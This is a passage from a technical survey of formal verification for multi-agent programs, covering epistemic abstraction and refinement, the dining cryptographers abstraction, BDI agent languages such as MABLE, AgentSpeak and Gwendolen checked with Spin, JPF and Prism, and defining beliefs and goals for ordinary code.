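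For positive statements, the approach can greatly reduce the number of states to check. The initial abstraction merges all states that allow the same actions and agree on the propositions in the formula. The paper's example is a protocol that sends 32 bits over an unreliable channel and has about 10¹⁹ reachable states. Four abstract states are enough to show that the sender and the channel may together be able to ensure that the receiver eventually knows a given bit. Another formula, about delivery of the whole message, is undefined at first and true after one refinement. These results were calculated by hand, and the paper presents the work as the theoretical basis for a later tool. The polynomial running time it proves also depends on a weak reading of what agents "may be able to ensure", in which an agent need not act the same way each time it is in the same local state.

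### Splitting an agent's local states

That procedure refines models with finitely many states. *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, extends the approach to systems with infinitely many states. It describes each agent's abstract local states with a list of predicates, and when a formula is undefined, it adds predicates to one agent's list.

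The procedure first traces the undefined value to a state and a part of the formula that is undefined there although everything it depends on has a definite value. If that part has the form Kᵢφ, the procedure picks two of agent i's actual local states that the abstraction has merged. It then computes a Craig interpolant, a condition that follows from the first local state, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both. This condition becomes a new predicate.

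In the heater example, we start with the single predicate r < 18 and ask whether the controller knows that t ≤ 16 when r is 15.

1. The answer is undefined, because a room at 18 degrees with a reading of 17 belongs to the same abstract local state.
2. The procedure compares r = 15 with r = 17. One possible interpolant is r ≤ 15.
3. With this new predicate, the abstract local state contains only readings of 15 or less. The sensor errs by at most one degree, so t ≤ 16 in all matching states, and the answer is "true".

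An interpolant such as r ≤ 16 would also separate the two readings, but it would prove only that t ≤ 17, and the procedure would need another round.

The paper's example is an auction in which each bid raises the price by one and each bidder has a fixed budget. The question is whether the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end, meaning that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. The first abstraction records little more than whether the price is zero and whether it is below the bidder's budget, which leaves the answer undefined. For a bidder with a budget of 10, the first refinement adds the predicate "the price is at most 2". The procedure settles the question only after it has separated every price up to each bidder's budget, which removes most of the reduction from abstraction. In other cases the refinement loop may never end, as with SLAM.

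In *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that a three-valued abstraction preserves definite answers about what agents can bring about when each agent sees only part of the system.

### Replacing the dining cryptographers with a trusted third party

An abstraction can preserve ignorance if it neither adds nor removes possibilities that matter to an agent. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) presents such an abstraction for protocols that use the dining cryptographers' method as a building block. In its general version of the method, each agent has a one-bit message, and certain pairs of agents share a random one-bit key in place of a coin. Each agent announces the XOR of its message and all its keys. The keys cancel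 out in the XOR of the announcements, as the coins did, leaving the XOR of the messages.

The abstract version has no keys. Each agent sends its message privately to a trusted third party, which announces the XOR of the messages. To show that the agents end up with the same knowledge in both versions, one has to show that the separate announcements reveal nothing more than their XOR. With three agents and a key for each pair, the following two situations look identical to agent 1.

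| Messages of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Key of 1 and 2 | Key of 1 and 3 | Key of 2 and 3 | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Agent 1 sees its own message, its own two keys and all three announcements. It cannot tell whether agent 2 or agent 3 sent the 1, because the keys in the two cases differ only in the one it cannot see. The same argument works in general, since for any other messages with the same XOR, some choice of hidden keys produces the same announcements. This requires enough hidden keys. If three agents sit in a line and only neighbours share keys, the middle agent holds both keys and can decode both of the other messages.

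The proof uses a bisimulation, a matching between the states of two models. Matched states agree on all relevant facts, and if an agent in one of them considers some state possible, then in the other it considers a matching state possible. Cohen and colleagues' abstraction needs matches in only one direction. Because a bisimulation has them in both directions, every formula about knowledge has the same truth value in the two models, including formulas with "does not know" and formulas about what one agent knows about another's knowledge. The result also covers programs that use the protocol many times with other steps in between. The result justifies models like the one-line benchmark program for program-epistemic logic, which replaced the cryptographers' separate announcements with their XOR.

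Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden applied the theorem to an anonymous broadcast system. In this system, n agents anonymously reserve slots in the first n rounds, one round per slot, and send their messages in those slots in the next n rounds. They used MCK, a model checker that supports perfect recall, to test whether the protocol keeps the senders anonymous.

| Agents | Rounds | With keys | With the trusted third party |
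|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 335 s | 3.1 s |
| 3 | 6 | 7,350 s | 17.8 s |
| 4 | 8 | out of memory | 249 s |
| 5 | 10 | out of memory | 1,990 s |

Anonymity held for three, four and five agents. The checks also confirmed that agents can learn from collisions. Suppose an agent sends a bit in its slot and the result is the opposite bit. The reservation round gave 1, so an odd number of agents chose this slot, and the number of other senders is even. Their messages have an XOR of 1, so an odd number of them sent 1 and an odd number sent 0. The agent therefore learns that at least one other agent sent each bit.

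This abstraction preserves every formula about knowledge, but it applies to only one protocol, and people had to invent it and prove it correct. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any interpreted system but covers fewer formulas.

### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Programmers often work in the opposite direction, from a loose specification to a detailed program. In the classical theory of refinement, the program may resolve any choice that the specification leaves open. It then has fewer possible behaviours than the specification, and removing behaviours can create knowledge.

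Suppose a specification sets a visible variable v to 0 or 1 and, independently, a hidden variable h to 0 or 1. Someone who sees v cannot tell which value h has. A program that chooses h and then copies it into v is a correct refinement in the classical sense, because the specification allows every result the program can produce, but anyone who sees v when this program runs knows h.

Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, proposes a stricter relation for sequential programs whose state has a visible and a hidden part. An implementation must reveal no more about the hidden part than its specification does. The copying program fails this test, and so does the heater with an exact sensor if we treat the temperature as hidden and the version with a sensor error as the specification. An exact reading is always among those the specification allows, but the controller learns more about the room's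 temperature from it.

### Letting the user choose what to remove

Most of these abstractions require someone who understands the theory. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a tool for people who know the application but not the algorithms. Its input is a model for the checker UPPAAL, which someone must already have extracted from the program or written by hand. The user lists variables to remove. The tool estimates which values each variable can have at each point in the model, then substitutes those values wherever the model uses the variable. The output has two versions, an over-approximation and an under-approximation. The tool never has to build the full set of states, which is usually the most computationally demanding step.

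The user can also merge several variables into one, or remove a variable only at certain points. In a model of the heater, removing r only after the program sets `low` keeps the link between the flag and the room.

The main test is a model of a postal election with three candidates. In the model, the authority must never receive more ballots than it sent out or send out more ballots than there are voters. One abstraction removes each voter's memory of the vote she cast and of the status of her voting declaration. A second also removes information about how she received her ballot papers.

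| Voters | Full model | Without the voter's memory | Without memory and delivery details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 million states, 25 s | 230,000 states, 1 s | 42,100 states, 0.6 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 2.3 million states, 20 s | 290,000 states, 5 s |
| 7 | out of memory | 22 million states, 304 s | 2 million states, 33 s |
| 8 | out of memory | out of memory | 14 million states, 357 s |

The requirement held in every case that fitted in memory. But the guarantee covers only temporal formulas, and Jamroga and Kim leave knowledge for future work with MCMAS. A later paper, *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covers systems in which time is continuous. The election example shows why the user would need to choose different variables to remove when checking knowledge. A voter's memory doesn't affect the number of ballots, so removing it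 is harmless when checking that number. But removing it would delete the variable needed to check whether a voter still knows how she voted.

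## Languages that declare beliefs and goals: MABLE, AgentSpeak and Agent Java PathFinder

The methods described so far can compute what a program knows, but none assigns it desires or intentions. Several research groups avoided this problem by using languages that require programmers to declare an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A model checker can then look these up in the program's state just as it looks up the value of a variable.

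### MABLE: a C-like language with mental states

Wooldridge himself worked on MABLE, an early language of this kind, which he, Huget and colleagues present in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006). Its compiler turns each program into a Promela model for Spin. Because nobody could derive BDI models from programs, MABLE uses a simpler logic, in which "believes", "desires" and "intends" refer to data structures in the program.

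The designers first considered an object-oriented language like Java. Promela has no objects, so they would have had to write something like the Java virtual machine in Promela, and the models would have become too large to check. They instead chose a language with C's loops, functions, arrays and structures, and added agents that exchange messages.

An agent's mental state in MABLE consists of nested sets of facts. Suppose agent 2 evaluates this expression:

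```
(believe agent1 (a == 10))
```

Agent 2 looks in its own belief set for the set that represents agent 1's beliefs. The expression is true if that inner set contains `a == 10`, whether or not agent 1 actually believes it.

The programmer can add and remove facts directly with `assert` and `retract`. An agent's beliefs also change when it executes `observe`, which is the only way it can learn the value of a "global" variable. The resulting belief stays the same if another agent later changes the variable. A heater controller could observe that t is 17 and still believe it after the room has warmed to 20 degrees. Beliefs in MABLE can therefore be false, unlike knowledge in an interpreted system.

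Messages are the third source of beliefs. A separate file specifies what must be true before an agent sends each type of message and what becomes true when another agent receives it. A developer can edit this file, without changing the agents' own code, to make recipients credulous, so that they believe whatever they are told, or sceptical, so that they believe only that the sender wants them to believe it.

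### From BDI claims to temporal logic

A MABLE program can include claims for Spin to check. This one requires agent a1, whenever it believes that a reactor has failed, to intend that agent a2 believes it too:

```
claim []((believe a1 reactorFailed)
         -> (intend a1 (believe a2 reactorFailed)));
```

The symbol `[]` means "always". Spin accepts LTL, which has no operators for belief or intention, so the compiler removes them.

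1. It replaces "for all agents" with a conjunction that has one part for each agent, and "for some agent" with a disjunction.
2. It replaces each mental operator with a test on the corresponding set of facts. In the example, the tests are whether a1's belief set contains `reactorFailed` and whether its intention set contains a belief of a2's with that content.
3. It gives each test the name of a new proposition, such as p or q. The claim becomes "always, if p then q", which Spin can check.

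Claims can also refer to the statement an agent is about to execute. For these claims, the compiler inserts code that sets a flag just before the statement and clears it just after. Nested beliefs greatly increase the number of states, so the compiler generates only the ones that the program and its claims need.

In a small test, Wooldridge and colleagues checked whether an agent believes `a == 10` whenever it is about to send that fact to another agent. This was true until they both deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and allowed the agent to send messages it did not believe.

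Their larger example is the contract net, a protocol for distributing tasks. A manager announces a task, two bidders accept it, refuse it or ask for a different reward, and the manager selects one of them. The program has about 250 lines. Wooldridge and colleagues report checking two claims, that an announced task is eventually awarded and that it is eventually performed for a different reward. Each check took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor and 256 megabytes of memory.

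The printed program casts doubt on both results. The task requires a capacity of 10, but each bidder's capacity can be 8, 10 or 15. If both have 8, they refuse and the manager awards the task to nobody, so Spin should have found a counterexample to the first claim. The formula for the second claim only compares the offered reward, 5, with a variable that the manager's selection function initially sets to 65,535. It therefore becomes true as soon as that function starts, whatever reward the bidders want. Declaring mental states makes such claims easy to write, but someone still has to check that the formula expresses the requirement.

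Bourahla and Benmohamed (2005), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems*, used links between possible worlds (accessibility relations), which MABLE does not. Their language, like MABLE, is imperative. Their tool builds a set of states for each agent from the program, then derives the links from the belief statements that are true in each state. If a sender's state contains "the receiver believes p", the tool links it to states of the receiver in which p is true. The tool builds the possible-worlds model automatically, but the programmer still declares the beliefs. In their example, the sender's code sets "the receiver believes p" to true after an acknowledgement arrives.

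### AgentSpeak(F): an agent language with fixed limits

AgentSpeak, designed by Anand Rao, is less like C. A program consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. For example, a robot at an incinerator needs only one plan:

```
+garbage(r2) : true <- burn(garb).
```

When the robot, r2, comes to believe there is garbage at its location, it burns the garbage. The condition `true` means the plan always applies.

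Bordini, Fisher and colleagues define AgentSpeak(F), a finite version of AgentSpeak, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. They translate it automatically into Promela for Spin or into Java for Java PathFinder (JPF). Promela has neither strings nor lists, so the translator represents each name by a number and stores beliefs, events and intentions in message channels. The resulting model contains an interpreter for each agent. In each cycle, the interpreter reads a message, updates the beliefs, chooses a plan for one event and executes one step of one intention. Spin explores all the ways the agents' cycles can interleave.

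Promela also requires a fixed size for every data structure, so the user has to specify the maximum number of beliefs, waiting events, active plans, stored messages and several other items. If an agent exceeds one of these limits during the search, an assertion fails and the verification stops. The Java version needs few such limits, but its user still has to make sure the data structures don't keep growing.

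The language itself has other restrictions. The arguments of a belief must be constants or variables, not compound terms. A goal cannot contain a variable that has no value yet. AgentSpeak programmers normally use such variables to return results, so they have to store the result as a belief instead and look it up afterwards.

Bordini and colleagues define the mental terms by what the interpreter has stored:

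- An agent believes a fact if its belief base contains it. Otherwise the agent counts as believing that the fact is false.
- It intends a goal if it has chosen a plan for that goal, even if the plan is suspended.
- It desires a goal if it intends it, or if the goal is still waiting for a plan.

In their case study, a second robot, r1, searches a grid of 25 squares for two pieces of garbage and takes them to r2. One requirement was that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its own location, there will eventually be garbage at r2's. This was false, although it seemed obviously right, because r1 can drop the last piece next to r2, which burns it before r1 updates its beliefs. At that moment r1 still believes there is garbage at its location, but there will never be any at r2's again. The other five requirements were true.

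### Agent Java PathFinder: checking the interpreter

Translating AgentSpeak into Promela was laborious, and every other agent language would have needed its own translator. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) avoided this by running agent programs on interpreters written in Java and checking those interpreters with Java PathFinder (JPF).

Their system has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters. It provides a belief base, a plan library, intentions, message boxes and common rules for how an agent reasons. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF with a language for stating requirements about agents. The developers used the AIL to write an interpreter for SAAPL in about a week and one for GOAL in about two weeks. They also wrote one for Gwendolen, a BDI language that came out of their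 early design work on the AIL. The system can check agents written in different languages together.

A check works as follows.

1. A translator turns the agent program into AIL objects.
2. JPF runs the interpreter on these objects. Where several agents could act next, or the program makes a random choice, JPF explores every alternative.
3. After each complete reasoning cycle, AJPF evaluates the mental terms in the requirement on the agents' current state.
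4. AJPF passes the resulting truth values to an automaton built from the requirement, which keeps track of whether the run so far can still violate it.

The requirement language is LTL with five additional kinds of statement.

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | f follows from agent a's beliefs, by the interpreter's own test |
| G(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
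| A(a, f) | the last action to change the environment was a's action f |
| P(f) | f can currently be perceived in the environment |

The usual test for beliefs applies the agent's rules, as the logic language Prolog does. If a heater agent has stored the belief `low_reading` and has a rule that `cold` follows from `low_reading`, then B(heater, cold) is true even though the belief base does not contain `cold`. The agent has no rule about temperatures of 18 degrees or less, so it does not believe that t ≤ 18. It may still know this in the sense used for interpreted systems.

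The statements cannot be nested in AJPF. It can check what an agent believes about a reactor, for instance, but unlike MABLE, it cannot express what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

### How AJPF evaluates a goal

An AIL agent stores each intention as a stack of rows, and each row pairs a planned step with the event that led to it. The agent doesn't keep a separate list of goals, so the interpreter finds them by searching these events for commitments.

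Dennis and colleagues use the example of a robot that has adopted the goal `clean`. Its plan is to go to room 1, provided it believes the room is dirty, and then to vacuum it. The definitions above give these results for the goal of going to room 1:

| Moment | Is it a goal? | Is it an intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Going to room 1 is only a future step in the plan for `clean` | no | no |
| The robot has committed to going there but has no plan for it yet | yes | no |
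| The robot has selected a plan, such as taking the stairs first | yes | yes |

At the second moment, the stack contains a row for the new goal, with a marker in place of a step to show that no plan exists yet. The marker distinguishes a goal from an intention.

The interpreter's designer decides when AJPF checks the agent's state. This is normally at the end of each reasoning cycle, because checking more often adds states to the model. If an interpreter commits to a goal and selects a plan within one cycle, the situation in the second row of the table never appears in the model. A requirement that depends on the difference between goals and intentions can therefore hold under one interpreter and fail under another for the same language.

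None of these statements uses an accessibility relation. When AJPF evaluates B(a, f) in a state, the result is a label on that state, like the value of a variable. Declared beliefs are therefore easier to handle in an abstraction than knowledge, because adding states to a model cannot change the belief base in an existing state. A proof on an over-approximation thus carries over to the program even if the LTL requirement contains "does not believe".

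### Replacing the environment with arbitrary percepts

JPF needs a complete Java program, so someone has to write the agents' environment as a Java class. This class receives the agents' actions and supplies their percepts, the facts they can perceive. For a robot, the class has to represent the physical world.

One cautious solution is to let percepts and messages arrive arbitrarily. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, uses a test program in which a Gwendolen agent leads a formation of four satellites. The agent assigns each satellite a position and waits for replies. Each time it acts, each possible message may or may not arrive, so AJPF explores every combination. A requirement that passes therefore holds even if the satellites reply late or never reply.

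This freedom makes it hard to prove that the leader will eventually achieve anything, because in some runs no satellite ever replies. The user can state the missing assumption in the formula. One requirement was roughly that the leader never believes something bad has happened, provided that whenever it tells satellite 1 its position, it eventually comes to believe that the satellite is holding that position. Anyone who relies on this result has to check the assumption about satellite 1 by other means.

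Verification with arbitrary percepts also does not check whether the agent's beliefs are correct. It covers how the agent responds to what it perceives, including false reports, but only for the kinds of percept that the Java class can generate.

### State counts and running times

Contract-net programs with one manager and a few bidders produced small models. For a version with three agents bidding for one task, Dennis and colleagues counted between 79 and 294 states, depending mainly on the temporal operators in the requirement. Checking whether one of two agents would eventually have a goal took 79 states, as did checking whether one of them would eventually intend it. The number of states grew exponentially as they added agents.

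The garbage robots were rewritten in Gwendolen for a direct comparison with the earlier work. The requirement was that robot r1 eventually intends to continue its search while believing that it is checking squares.

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(F) translated to Promela, checked with Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| AgentSpeak(F) translated to Java, checked with JPF | 236,946 | almost 19 hours |
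| Gwendolen, checked with AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the older Java version but still averaged less than one state per second, compared with about 5,000 for Spin. JPF had also become faster in the meantime, so the last two rows do not show exactly how much the new design saved.

The number of states is low because AJPF treats long stretches of the interpreter's work as single steps and ignores counters and other bookkeeping data when it compares states. Each remaining step is slow because JPF's virtual machine has to execute many bytecode instructions. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the general design is no less efficient than the earlier one for AgentSpeak alone, and that using Spin instead of JPF could make checking considerably faster.

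### Exporting the model to Spin

While AJPF explores a program, it builds a compact copy of the transition system outside JPF's virtual machine. Each state in the copy is only a number and a list of truth values, such as false for "the leader believes that satellite 1 is holding its position". The two-stage method writes this copy to a file in another model checker's language. Hunter and colleagues had already used JPF this way for Brahms, a language for simulating how people and machines work together, but without direct support for beliefs and intentions.

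The exported file is perhaps the result from this line of work that most directly addresses Wooldridge's question. It is a formal model, extracted automatically from an agent program, in which each state records what the agent believes or intends. It contains only the mental statements the user asked for, and the interpreter defines their meaning.

Dennis and colleagues expected the export to save time as requirements became more complex. They tested this on the satellite leader by adding assumptions to a requirement one at a time.

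| Assumptions in the requirement | AJPF alone | AJPF building the model | Spin checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

For a single requirement there is practically no gain in speed, because nearly all the time goes into running the Java interpreter, which both methods have to do. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, reported a small gain, with the time for four assumptions falling from 9 minutes 22 seconds to 8 minutes 37 seconds, but the later measurements do not confirm it.

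The time savings come from reusing the model. Building one model with all the necessary truth values takes about 22 minutes, and Spin then checks all six requirements in about another minute. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the first five, and it could not check the sixth because it ran out of stack space while building the automaton for the formula.

Exporting a model has drawbacks too. When AJPF checks one requirement, it can stop exploring a path as soon as the path satisfies it, but a reusable model has to include the rest of the path too. Dennis and colleagues also note that if a program needs certification, the authority might have to approve Spin as well as AJPF.

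### Adding probabilities with Prism

The second target, Prism, is a model checker that calculates probabilities. JPF explores random choices without recording how likely they are, so the developers added a Java class, `Choice`. When the program runs normally, `Choice` picks an option at random according to given probabilities. During a check, AJPF explores every option and labels each arrow in the model with its probability.

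The example is an unmanned aircraft with three Gwendolen plans. This one makes it avoid other aircraft:

```
+collision : {B airborne} <- evade;
```

If the agent believes that it is airborne and comes to believe that a collision is coming, it takes evasive action. The environment contains a radar that detects a coming collision with probability 0.9. AJPF can check that whenever the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades. Prism calculates a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades whenever a collision can be perceived, whether or not the agent has noticed it.

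That number only reproduces the radar's reliability, so it is more a test of the translation than of the aircraft. The result was less obvious in the earlier version's more complex model, where the aircraft also took off, dealt with air traffic control and received instructions from a navigation system. In that model, the probability of evasive action when a collision could be perceived fell to 30 per cent, because the aircraft might land or change its heading instead.

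Prism added little to the running time. In the later work, AJPF took 19 seconds to build the largest aircraft model, which had 408 states, and Prism took 1.3 seconds to check it.

### Declared attitudes and ordinary Java

These tools arguably leave Wooldridge's question about ordinary programs unanswered, because they work only if the programmer has used a special language and labelled the beliefs and goals. AJPF does check Java, but the Java is an interpreter, and the beliefs and goals belong to the agent program that it interprets.

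The labels also get their meaning only from the surrounding code. If we rename the belief `collision` to `sunshine` throughout the aircraft's program and its environment, the aircraft flies exactly as before. But B(ua, collision) is now never true, so the requirement "if the agent believes there will be a collision, it evades" passes whether or not the aircraft evades. Knowledge defined by local states doesn't have this problem, because renaming variables does not change which states the agent can tell apart.

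The main reply is that AJPF checks the code that runs, whereas the Remote Agent's modellers had to trust that their handwritten model matched the Lisp program. In AJPF, the beliefs and goals in the requirement are the same data that the interpreter uses to select actions. A wrong answer about whether the aircraft believes there will be a collision would therefore come from an error in looking up the belief, not from a questionable theory of what the aircraft thinks. Designers of safety-critical systems can choose their language, so they may find the restriction acceptable.

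The reply is strongest if the deployed agent uses the same AIL interpreter. Dennis and colleagues compare choosing between this interpreter and a language's standard one to choosing between two C compilers, but they acknowledge that standard interpreters are often faster and easier to use. They also did not prove that their version of GOAL is equivalent to the published one. The reply is weaker for MABLE, because Spin runs a translation of the program, and generating Java from MABLE programs was still only a plan.

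Even with the same interpreter, AJPF does not check every part of a real robot. An action such as picking up an object usually calls conventional control software, but in the model the Java environment replaces both that software and the physical world. AJPF therefore verifies the decision to pick up the object but not the movement of the arm.

AJPF can in principle also check programs built on JACK, a set of Java classes for beliefs, goals and plans that has no formal semantics. Someone would have to decide what counts as a reasoning step and write methods that report whether an agent believes or wants something. Checking ordinary Java, which lacks such classes, would require the same methods, but there they would amount to a theory of the program's beliefs and goals, and AJPF doesn't help to develop one.

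### Newer languages, robots and proofs

In the 2020s, Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet of KU Leuven developed vGOAL, a variant of GOAL intended for verification. An interpreter uses a vGOAL specification to make decisions for a robot, and a translator converts the same specification into input for standard model checkers. This avoids running an interpreter inside JPF, which is slow, but the user has to trust that the translator and the vGOAL interpreter interpret the specification in the same way.

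Safe-ROS (2025), an architecture by a group that includes Louise Dennis, uses an agent with declared beliefs and goals for only a small part of a robot. Conventional software does the robot's normal work, while a separate safety system monitors it. In the group's demonstration with a nuclear inspection robot, the safety system was an agent that stopped the robot when it got too close to an obstacle. An agent that makes so few decisions is much easier to check exhaustively, and developers do not have to rewrite the rest of the software in an agent language.

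Other researchers use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. Alexander Birch Jensen of the Technical University of Denmark formalized GOAL in one of them, Isabelle/HOL, so that people can prove properties of GOAL agents from the definition of the language. Such a proof doesn't have to enumerate states, so it can cover agents with infinitely many states, but an expert has to do work that a model checker would do automatically.

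## False beliefs and undeclared goals

Ordinary C and Java programs do not declare beliefs or goals that a model checker could read. A checker can still compute what such a program knows, given the reachable states and a choice of what belongs to its local state. Knowledge in this sense is always true, so belief, which can be false, needs a different definition.

### Belief as a chosen set of runs

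In 2005 Su, Sattar and colleagues, in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, proposed a definition that allows false beliefs but still refers only to computations. A run is one complete history of the system, continuing without end. Their model contains the runs that the program and its environment can produce and, for each agent, three smaller sets:

- B contains the runs that are possible from the agent's point of view.
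- D contains the runs that the agent desires. Every run in D must also be in B.
- I contains the runs in which the agent acts on its intentions. These can lie outside B and D, because an intended series of actions may miss its goal or lead to something the agent thought impossible.

The agent believes φ if, in every run in B, φ is true at every moment when the agent's local state is the same as it is now. Desire and intention are defined the same way, with D or I in place of B. If B contains all the runs of the system, belief is the same as knowledge. The agent can believe something false if B leaves out the run that is actually taking place.

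Suppose the heater controller assumes that its sensor is exact. B then contains only the runs in which every reading equals t. At the end of a cycle with `low` = 1, t is at most 17 in all of these runs, so the controller believes that t ≤ 17, although it knows only that t ≤ 18. If the room is at 18 degrees and the sensor has just returned 17, the belief is false. This model still includes the runs with sensor errors, which the model with an exact sensor stub leaves out. The exact runs determine only the controller's beliefs.

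The definition can also produce contradictory beliefs. In the version of the program that keeps r, a room at 30 degrees can give a reading of 31. No run with an exact sensor contains that local state, so the condition for belief holds trivially for every statement, and the controller believes both that t = 5 and that t = 30. Su and colleagues therefore add a version of the definition in which the agent has several sets of runs in a fixed order and uses the first set that fits its current local state. If the heater's second set allows for sensor errors, a reading of 31 makes the controller drop the assumption of an exact sensor and believe, correctly, that t = 30.

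Su and colleagues tried the basic definition on two robots that clean a grid of nine squares. Robot r1 initially believes that three particular squares are dirty, but one of them is clean. Their prototype checked each of three formulas in about a second or less. One formula, that r1 eventually cleans the third square once it intends to go there, was false because r1 need not clean a square it finds clean.

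### Who chooses the runs

The modellers chose the robots' beliefs, desires and intentions themselves and wrote a separate submodule for each, in a language similar to that of NuSMV, another model checker. They say it would be satisfying to derive such a model from a C or Java program, but they use abstract finite-state programs for simplicity. *Observation-Based Logic of Knowledge, Belief, Desire and Intention* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2006) later extended the approach to represent knowledge as a set of runs too.

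The model is computationally grounded, since every formula describes runs of a program. This gives "believes" an exact meaning, but it does not determine which beliefs a given program has. The heater's code is the same whichever runs we put in B. At the end of a cycle with `low` = 1, the controller believes that t ≤ 16 if it assumes that the sensor always reads one degree too high, and that t ≤ 18 if it assumes that the sensor always reads one degree too low.

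We cannot infer the assumption from the threshold without knowing the goal. If the programmer wanted heat at 17 degrees or below and at no other temperature, `r < 18` would be right for an exact sensor, and the controller has a false belief. But a programmer who knows about the sensor error could write the same condition to guarantee heat at 16 degrees or below and prevent it above 18, in which case the controller has no such false belief.

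An algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) works from goals to a picture of the world. The algorithm is given the agent's utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. It then mixes two changes to the environment in varying proportions and looks for the proportion at which the agent's choice switches. This proportion helps determine how variables in the environment depend on one another. The method needs an agent that chooses well after each change, but the heater program applies the same rule whatever happens.

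The heater's belief model is the same C program with a different sensor stub, so once somebody has stated the assumption about the sensor, a tool could extract both models from the same code. A checker could then search for a state in which the controller believes that t ≤ 17 and is wrong. It would find a room at 18 degrees with a reading of 17, which would show the engineer where the design depends on a false assumption.

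The modeller has at least as much freedom in choosing desires, and an obvious choice can make them trivial. Suppose the sensor in B is exact and D contains the runs in which the room is always at 18 degrees or more. In those runs `low` is never 1, so as soon as the room gets cold, the controller trivially desires every statement. A better D contains the runs in which the room always warms back up to 18 degrees after falling below it.

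Because D lies within B, an agent also desires everything it believes. Rao and Georgeff's dental patient believes that a filling always causes pain, so if he desired the filling, he would also desire the pain. Su and colleagues soften this consequence by reading the formula for desire as "the agent's goal implies φ".

### The argument against reading goals off behaviour

If a tool chose D itself by looking for the goal that the program's behaviour serves best, that goal would be no use for finding mistakes, according to the following argument.

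1. The formal model of a program consists of its possible runs and perhaps a division of its states into local parts. It has no separate entry for what anyone wanted the program to do.
2. Many goals fit the same runs, as we saw with the heater's ten lines of code. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that some odd utility function fits any behaviour at all. One example is a function that rewards a program for doing exactly what it does.
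3. A tool that has only the runs must therefore choose the goal that they fit best.
4. A program with a mistake in it can fit a different goal perfectly. Suppose the programmer inverts the flag by typing `low = (r >= 18)`. The program now heats warm rooms and leaves cold rooms cold, so the tool concludes that its goal is to drive the temperature away from 18 degrees.
5. A requirement can expose a mistake only if the program violates it, and the heater with the inverted flag satisfies the goal that the tool has chosen for it.

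A goal derived from behaviour alone therefore cannot show that the behaviour is wrong.

The argument is less convincing for isolated mistakes, because a tool can be designed to favor simple goals over complicated ones. If the heater worked properly at every temperature except 12 degrees, "heat the room when it is cold" would be a much simpler goal than one with an exception for 12. The tool could infer the simple goal and report the exception as a possible fault. The inverted flag leaves no exception to report, because the program consistently does the opposite of what the programmer wanted.

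Knowledge does not have this problem, because it does not depend on what the programmer had in mind. In the program with the inverted flag, when `low` = 1 at the end of the cycle, the last reading was 18 or more, so the controller knows that t ≥ 17.

A person reading the code would probably notice the mistake anyway, because a variable called `low` should not be 1 when the reading is high. The name is evidence of what the programmer intended, but a transition system does not depend on names.

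### Goals recovered from comments

In *Reverse Engineering Goal Models from Legacy Code* (2005), Yu, Wang and colleagues used evidence of this kind. They work in requirements engineering, where a goal is something that people with an interest in a system want from it. A goal model breaks such a goal into smaller ones, which may all be necessary or may be alternatives. Their method has eight steps, summarized below.

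1. A programmer divides the code into blocks at its comments and turns each block into a procedure named after the comment.
2. If the program jumps around, as a website does when a user follows links, the analyst draws it as a diagram of states and transitions and groups small steps into larger ones.
3. The analyst turns the diagram back into a program, and an existing compiler removes the jumps. Only sequences, branches and loops remain.
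4. A tool converts this structure into a tree of goals. A sequence becomes a goal that needs all its parts, and a branch becomes a goal with alternatives.
5. The analyst switches off statements and runs the functional tests again. If the program still passes, the goal behind the statement concerns a quality such as security or ease of use.
6. Further tests link each of these goals to a particular quality.

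The first case study was SquirrelMail, a web-based email program with more than 70,000 lines of PHP. Its login page shrank from 185 lines to a short list of calls such as `show_logo` and `load_theme`. In the finished goal model, logging in contributes to security, and reporting errors contributes to usability.

The other program in *Reverse Engineering Goal Models from Legacy Code* is Columba, an email program with 144,916 lines of Java, more than a fifth of them comments. The analysis started from its main start-up routine, which has 81 lines. The comment "prompt user for profile", for example, became the name of a procedure and then of a goal. The routine yielded 22 basic goals, 13 of which served qualities. Showing a splash screen is one of these, since the program can send and receive email without it. The resulting account of how Columba starts is readable but covers only a tiny part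 of the code.

People did much of this work. The programming environment Eclipse could extract a procedure once someone had selected the lines, but the tool for grouping states and transitions did not exist yet. Someone also had to write the tests, which required knowing what the program was supposed to do.

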